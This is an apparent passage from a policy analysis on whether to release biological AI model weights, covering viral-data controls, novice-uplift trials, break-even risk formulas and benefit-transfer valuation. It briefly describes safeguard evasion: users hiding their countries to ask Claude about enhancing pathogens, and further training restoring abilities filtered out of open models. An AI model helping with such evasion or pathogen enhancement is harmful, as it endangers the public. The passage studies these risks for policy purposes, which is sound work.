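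- Levels 2 to 4 would mainly cover data that link a virus's genes or proteins to its behaviour. The strictest controls would apply to data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous.

The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, and governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak. For especially sensitive data, approved scientists would run their code inside a secure computing environment instead of downloading the files. They could not take the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data out of that environment, so the proposal would also restrict some weights.

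Some evidence suggests that controlling data would work. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how viruses behave matter more than sequences alone. They acknowledge that some models already use sequences to predict how well a virus will thrive, and say that they would have to revise the levels if such models became good enough.

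More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Michael Imperiale co-wrote a companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), and also co-chaired the National Academies committee (Fuller, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, 2025). His two positions are consistent, because the committee found the current risk limited but advised the government to watch for new datasets that could change this. It also urged agencies to create more public biological data for training AI.

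Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls could make it safer to release models openly. If so, restricting a small amount of data might allow developers to release more weights. Developers also restrict models for commercial reasons, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3, and data controls would not remove those reasons.

### Laboratory work is still a barrier

Supporters of openness reply that a design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it in a laboratory. The National Academies committee agreed that physical production was a significant barrier.

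*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI chatbots help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI chatbots as well as the internet, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

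The chatbots helped people get further through the individual steps. The researchers estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so there may have been no benefit. The effect was much clearer on computer-based biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to chatbots raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

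The laboratory trial is good evidence that chatbots from mid-2025 did not enable beginners to do a virologist's work. It is weaker evidence about newer chatbots, and weaker still about trained biologists using specialised models. Kaelber notes that the share of designed proteins that attach to their target rose from about one in 1,000 in 2022 to about half in 2025. A small team can now make progress that once required a much larger one. It still needs laboratory supplies, so the barrier remains, but more groups can probably overcome it than in 2022.

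### Public data, defenders and added risk

Another reply, that the data are already public, is true of many viral sequences, and restricting GenBank today would not remove the copies people have made. It is less true of the measurements that the new proposals mainly target. The National Academies committee found that few datasets were good enough to train models of how pathogens spread or cause disease. Many of the most sensitive data may not exist yet, so governments still have time to decide how laboratories should share them.

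Openness also helps defenders. The committee expects AI to help develop vaccines and antibodies faster and detect outbreaks better. The Arc Institute's viruses could help treat drug-resistant bacteria, which kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States. Kaelber expects biological AI to deliver cures before it causes harm.

Any estimate of benefits should include these gains, but count them only once. A survey of EMBL-EBI's users already includes virologists, so adding a separate sum for better vaccines could repeat part of what they reported. Many defenders work for hospitals, universities or public health agencies that a developer could approve for access, so their needs are a stronger reason to build the models than to let everybody download them. Still, a developer approving users one by one might have rejected a project as broad as the Seoul laboratory's viral collection.

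Supporters are right that only the added risk should count, and the National Academies committee used this standard. A model that duplicates existing open ones adds very little risk, but the first open model with a dangerous new ability could add much more, even if its developer uses the same licence and describes it the same way.

Small additions can still accumulate. NTI found steady, incremental progress in biological AI tools in spring 2026. If ten developers in turn release models, each slightly more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully say that their own release changed little. But people may be able to do something with the tenth model that they could not have done with the first.

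### Copies that nobody can recall

If an archive's staff discover that an entry is dangerous, they can remove it from the website and leave the rest in place. Copies may survive, and Axios points out that nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web. But new visitors will no longer find the entry by an ordinary search, and the archive will stop updating it.

Developers can take weights off their own websites, but they can't delete the copies that people have downloaded. Those copies can still make predictions, including for sequences that nobody had thought of when the developer released the model. Further training can sometimes restore abilities that developers left out of an open model, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

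The developer of an open model also learns less about misuse. Kaelber reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its chatbot, Claude, for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic could detect these requests because people use Claude through its service. A developer would receive no record of similar requests if the model ran on somebody else's computer. The five cases don't show that the users could have carried out an attack.

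Waiting has some value because a developer can offer hosted access first and release the weights later, but can't take the weights back once they are released. Suppose that releasing the weights would add £2 million a year to the benefits of a hosted service, so a year's delay for safety tests costs £2 million. If there is a 1% chance that the tests will reveal a problem, and releasing a model with that problem would cause an expected £500 million of harm, the tests prevent £5 million of harm on average and the delay is worthwhile. If the expected harm were only £100 million, the tests would prevent £1 million on average and the developer should release at once.

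### A break-even calculation

The same reasoning gives a simple test for any release. Let *B* be its yearly benefit after costs, *H* the size of a possible harm, and *p* the yearly probability of that harm that the release adds. The expected harm is *p* × *H* a year, which cancels the benefit when

*p* = *B* / *H*

The table shows this break-even probability for a model that brings a yearly benefit of £10 million. All the numbers are illustrative.

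| Size of harm (*H*) | Added yearly probability that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| £100 million | 1 in 10 |
| £10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| £1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| £10 trillion | 1 in 1 million |

A model that could contribute only to a local poisoning might belong in the top row. Its release would be worthwhile unless it made such an attack very likely. A model that could contribute to a pandemic belongs near the bottom, where even a tiny increase in the probability of one would cancel the benefit.

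The probability in the table is the increase caused by the release, not the total. If a trillion-pound harm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year anyway, a release that makes it 10% more likely adds 1 in 100,000, which is enough to cancel the £10 million. Nobody can measure so small a change directly, least of all with a trial of 153 participants. Anyone who uses the formula for a pandemic has to rely on expert judgement, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100.

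The four estimates of EMBL-EBI's benefits differ by up to a factor of seven, so choosing a different one would change the break-even probability by at most that factor. Raising the harm from £100 million to £1 trillion changes it by a factor of 10,000. For a model with any plausible link to a pandemic, a more precise estimate of the benefits would therefore do little to help decide whether to release it.

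The formula also assumes that the benefit and the risk last equally long. Suppose scientists use the model for four years, gaining £40 million in total, but the copies could contribute to a trillion-pound harm for 20 years. The break-even probability falls from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 500,000. It would fall less if better open models appeared after four years, because the old copies would then add little risk.

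Finally, *B* should include only the benefit that the release adds beyond the next best option. If a hosted service would provide £8 million of the £10 million annual benefit, releasing the weights adds £2 million a year. For a trillion-pound harm, the break-even probability is then 1 in 500,000, even if the benefit and the risk last equally long. The risk should be adjusted in the same way, since some people would manage to misuse the hosted service too.

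## Applying an archive's return to a set of weights

EMBL-EBI reports benefits worth 108 times its costs. Applying that ratio to a protein model that cost £30 million to train would predict a benefit of about £3.2 billion. Economists call this method benefit transfer. They have used it widely to value rivers, forests and other natural places without a market price, and they have tested how large its errors are.

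### Carrying over a number or a formula

Economists call the place where a survey measured the value the study site, and the place they want to value the policy site. The simplest transfer carries over a single number. If households near one river would pay £20 a year for cleaner water, the analyst assumes that households near another river would pay £20 too. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives a common adjustment for income:

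value at policy site = value at study site × (*Y*ₚ / *Y*ₛ)^*e*

*Y*ₚ and *Y*ₛ are average incomes at the policy and study sites, and *e* is how strongly willingness to pay responds to income. If people at the second river earn half as much and *e* is 1, the estimate falls from £20 to £10.

An analyst can also transfer a whole formula from the original survey, such as one relating willingness to pay to income, age and education, and enter the figures for the new population. Substitutes should also affect the value, since a river with few alternatives nearby is worth more to its visitors than an otherwise identical river with many. The total value depends on the number of people as much as on the value per person. The OECD describes a decision about taking water from the River Kennet in England that a judicial review overturned after finding that the valuation had counted 75 times too many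 households.

To test a transfer, economists also survey the second site and compare the two values. *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors* (Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, 2013) collected 1,071 of these comparisons from 31 studies. Half of the transfers came within 39% of the surveyed value. But according to Kaul and colleagues' slides on the work, the mean error was 172% and the largest was 7,496%, where the transferred value was about 76 times the surveyed one.

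Even these tests may understate the error in a transfer. *Guidance to Enhance the Validity and Credibility of Environmental Benefit Transfers* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody can observe willingness to pay directly. The tests therefore compare one estimate with another, and if both surveys exaggerate by the same amount, the transfer looks accurate.

Formulas did better than single numbers in Kaul and colleagues' collection. In *Making benefit transfers work*, Bateman, Brouwer and colleagues recommend a simple average for similar sites and a formula for dissimilar ones. But a formula improves a transfer only if it includes whatever makes the second site different. In *Benefit transfer in Europe*, Ready, Navrud and colleagues asked people in five countries what they would pay to avoid episodes of ill health. Transfers between countries were wrong by 38% on average,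 and adjusting for income, health and other characteristics didn't help, because none of these explained why the countries differed.

Sullivan and colleagues applied EMBL-EBI's numbers to the Protein Data Bank, which is like applying one river's estimated value to another river. Archives and weights differ much more than two archives do, but some of the differences are known, including how long people use them and what else they could use. That favours using a formula to adjust for them. The error is still likely to be larger than in the environmental tests, which mostly compare goods of the same kind. Kaul and colleagues also found larger errors for changes in quality than for changes in quantity, and a new model usually offers better predictions as well as more of them.

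*Measurement, generalization, and publication* (Rosenberger and Stanley, 2006) traces transfer errors to the three sources in its title, all of which could affect a transfer from archives to weights. Measurement error could arise if EMBL-EBI's users misjudged the time they save, and generalization error if weights do not resemble archives. Publication error could arise because researchers prefer to study successful models such as AlphaFold 2.

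### A formula for releasing weights

The value of a release can be written as

value = Σₜ (*N*ₜ × *h* × *v* × *s*) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ − *C*

*N*ₜ is the number of users in year *t*, where the first year is year 0, and *h* is the hours the model saves each user per year. *v* is the value of an hour. *s* is the share of the saving that would not have happened without this release, and *r* is the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less. *C* is the cost, including any expected harm from misuse.

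Frontier Economics estimates the value of time saved at £11.8 billion by multiplying 520,000 users by about 493 hours each (11 hours a week for 45 weeks) and £46 an hour. The numbers of users and hours come from EMBL-EBI's web logs and user survey, and the hourly value is the 2021 study's salary-based estimate, adjusted for inflation. The share *s* is 1 because survey respondents compared having the resources with not having them.

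Setting *s* at 67%, Frontier Economics' figure for users who could not readily replace their main resource, would be a mistake. Someone who could replace a resource with a week's work has presumably already counted that week as time saved, so multiplying by 67% would adjust for ease of replacement twice.

The table starts from EMBL-EBI's inputs and changes them one at a time to describe a hypothetical protein model. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

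| Input changed | New value | First-year benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | EMBL-EBI's own inputs | £11.8 billion |
| Users | 20,000 (assumed) | £454 million |
| Hours saved per user | 50 a year (assumed) | £46 million |
| Value of an hour | £46, as for EMBL-EBI | £46 million |
| Share due to this release | 25% (assumed) | £11.5 million |

The assumption of 50 hours has some basis. EMBL-EBI's 493 hours cover about 30 resources, but the typical respondent to the 2016 survey used nine, and dividing the hours evenly among nine gives about 55 each. The 25% figure is based on the assumption that a hosted version of the model and a database of its predictions would have provided the other three quarters of the benefit.

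The formula treats every user as equally valuable, which probably overstates the benefit of a very popular model. An ecosystem's value often doesn't grow in proportion to its size. De Salvo, Giuffrida and colleagues found in *A global spatial meta-regression analysis of mangrove valuation studies* that larger mangrove areas tend to be worth less per hectare. The value of a model may also grow more slowly than its number of users. The laboratories with most to gain may adopt it first, so doubling the number of users could produce much less than double the value.

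### How long people use it and how long the knowledge lasts

If a model's benefit is £11.5 million in its first year, its total benefit depends heavily on how quickly people stop using it. The next table uses a discount rate of 3.5%, the British government's standard rate, which Frontier Economics also use.

| Pattern of use | Total value, in first-year benefits | Total for the hypothetical model |
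|---|---|---|
| Constant for 30 years | 19.0 | £219 million |
| Shrinks by 5% a year for 30 years | 11.2 | £129 million |
| Shrinks by 20% a year | 4.4 | £51 million |
| Halves every year | 1.9 | £22 million |

An archive that curators keep up to date might follow one of the first two rows. A model probably belongs in a lower row, but it is uncertain which one. Trišović and colleagues found that the models biologists adopt are four years old on average. A 20% annual decline in each model's use would produce that average if developers released equally popular models at a steady rate. This is only a rough guide, because real releases are neither steady nor equally popular, and AlphaFold 2 alone accounts for much of the four-year figure.

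Frontier Economics' own rates of 5% and 15% a year describe how fast the knowledge from a year's research loses its value, not how fast people stop using a model. A biologist might use a model once to work out what a protein does, and other scientists could rely on her finding for decades. If an analyst assumed that use of a model falls by 5% a year when it actually halves, the total would be almost six times too high.

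The same calculation can include both how long the model is used and how long the resulting knowledge lasts. Frontier Economics puts the yearly return on research at 40% of its cost, and under its projections a year's research is worth 2.2 to 7 times that return. For the hypothetical model, the £11.5 million of time saved in the first year would yield £4.6 million a year, or £10 million to £32 million over the life of the knowledge. If use halves every year, the research from all years is worth £20 million to £62 million. This is another way of valuing the same saved hours, so it should replace the £22 million rather than be added to it.

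### When a rival arrives

If a rival of the same quality comes out with open weights after six months, users could switch to it, and the hypothetical model's release would have added only half of the first year's benefit, or £5.8 million instead of £22 million. If the rival can do only 80% of what the model does, the release still adds a fifth of the later benefit, for a total of about £9 million.

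The EMBL-EBI survey shows how much an alternative can reduce the hours saved. Respondents estimated that it would take a median of 8 hours to find an equivalent of their main resource elsewhere, and 150 hours to re-create it, if they could. Suppose the same times applied to the hypothetical model's 20,000 users. If another open model exists, each user saves 8 hours once, worth £7.4 million in total. If they would have to build a replacement, each saves 150 hours, worth £138 million in total. The second figure assumes that all of them would build one, which is unlikely.

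Whether rivals build their own version of a model may depend on whether the developer releases the weights. Other groups built copies of AlphaFold 3 partly because DeepMind restricted it. Had it been open, they might have spent their time and money on something else. An analyst should therefore estimate what rivals would do if the developer kept the weights private, which may differ from what they did after a release.

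### Whether to count the cost of training

A government deciding whether to pay for a new open model must count the training cost. Once a model is trained, its developer can ignore that cost when deciding whether to release it, just as Frontier Economics leave out the cost of creating EMBL-EBI's data.

The two decisions also need different values of *s*. For a finished model, *s* is the share of the benefit that a hosted version would not have provided. For a new model, it is the share that would not have existed if nobody had trained the model. The table assumes that release costs £2 million, training costs £30 million, computing costs £100 per user per year, and use halves every year.

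| Decision | Alternative | *s* (assumed) | Benefit | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a finished model | Host the same model | 25% | £22 million | £2 million | 11 |
| Train a model and release it | No such model | 60% | £53 million | £36 million | 1.5 |

Users' computing appears only in the second row because a hosted version would need computing too. Mixing the rows gives misleading ratios. Dividing the £53 million by the £2 million cost of release gives 27, but this counts everything the model does as a benefit of the release. Dividing the £22 million by the full £36 million gives 0.6, which would wrongly suggest that the model was not worth training.

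The ratio of 108 doesn't apply to either decision because it compares a year's benefits with a year's running costs, while training is a single payment made before any benefit. On these assumptions, the £30 million model would produce about £53 million in benefits, not the £3.2 billion that a ratio of 108 implies. More optimistic assumptions could raise the £53 million estimate a great deal.

### Which inputs decide the answer

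The benefit is the product of the inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the benefit. The inputs with the widest ranges of plausible values therefore matter most. The ranges below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from a study.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low | Evidence for biological models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 100,000 | 20 | Downloads, papers and developers' own counts |
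| Hours saved per user per year | 5 | 500 | 100 | The AlphaFold studies count papers and structures instead |
| Value of an hour | £30 | £60 | 2 | Salaries |
| Share due to the release | 2% | 80% | 40 | The AlphaFold studies did not vary access to the weights |
| Total in first-year benefits | 1.9 | 11.2 | 6 | Ages of the models that papers use |

The release is worth about £29,000 with every input at its low value and about £27 billion with every input at its high value. Neither extreme is likely, but an analyst could get almost any result in between by choosing the hours saved and the share due to the release. A better estimate of salaries would barely narrow the range.

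Uses of a model are easier to count than to value. Trišović and colleagues estimate that 60,500 papers across all sciences used a foundation model in 2023 and another 20,700 customised one, but the model may have saved an afternoon's work on some of those papers and a year's on others. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) found about 850 Protein Data Bank entries, up to January 2023, whose accompanying papers used AlphaFold 2. If the model saved 150 hours of work on each entry, which is a made-up figure, the saving was worth £5.9 million. That would cover only one kind of use, and much of the saving might have been possible with the AlphaFold database alone.

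### Studies that could measure them

A developer could measure the share of the return due to releasing a model's weights by randomizing which laboratories get them first. Suppose 800 laboratories ask for a new model. All of them get hosted access immediately, and a random half also get the weights. The rest get the weights a year later. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be equally ambitious and well funded, which is not true of scientists who choose to adopt a model and those who don't.

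If laboratories with the weights save 60 hours per user in the first year and those with only hosted access save 45, the weights account for 15 of the 60 hours, so *s* is 25%. A third group with only a database of predictions would show how much hosted access adds. The hosted version would have to be the same model with generous usage limits, because otherwise the experiment would measure the effect of a poor service. A comparison with the original AlphaFold Server would have this problem.

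If the researchers counted papers, and the average laboratory published five relevant ones during the study with a standard deviation of five, they would need about 390 laboratories in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference, by the standard sample-size formula. Logs of working time might show a difference sooner. They would also let the researchers measure the hours saved, which the AlphaFold studies did not do.

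Such an experiment has its own problems. Laboratories might pass the weights on, although the developer could mark each copy, as DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3. Those waiting for the weights might postpone projects, which would exaggerate the benefit of having them. Laboratories that have the weights might build tools that help those still waiting, which would hide some of the benefit. A developer should run the experiment only with a low-risk model, since it can't take the weights back if the study reveals a danger.

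A developer with several models, such as one for each group of organisms, could instead release them to everybody in random order. Economists would then compare research on organisms whose model came out early with research on the others. This would capture the benefit of tools that laboratories share, and nobody could spoil the comparison by passing on a copy. But ten models would give only ten groups to compare, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.

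Usage logs could help with models that are already public. ColabFold's server receives the sequences that people want to run through AlphaFold 2, so its operators could count how many already had a structure in the AlphaFold Database on the day of the request. Those users could have looked up the structure instead, unlike people with mutated or newly designed proteins. Publishing only the totals would keep the sequences confidential. The count would miss laboratories that run everything on their own machines, which may need the weights most.

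Logs would also improve on Hill and Stein's comparison of proteins with and without a measured structure. For each protein, EMBL-EBI could count visits to its page in the database, and ColabFold could count requests to predict its structure. Economists could then see whether research on proteins without a measured structure grew fastest for those that people looked up or those they ran through ColabFold. This alone would not prove that either kind of access caused the growth, because scientists look up proteins they already plan to study. A stronger test would use changes in access unrelated to scientists' interest, such as a long server outage or the addition of a batch of structures to the database.

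One good study of one model would still not be enough to predict the value of the next. *Generalisability* describes a review by Eva Vivalt (2020) of 635 papers on 20 types of development programme, in which one study correctly predicted the direction of a similar study's result only 61% of the time. Protein models may be more predictable than development programmes, but only repeated studies could show that. Even environmental economics has been weak on repetition. According to the OECD, *Methods, trends and controversies in contemporary benefit transfer* (Johnston and Rosenberger, 2010) criticised researchers for preferring new methods to the straightforward valuations that transfers depend on.
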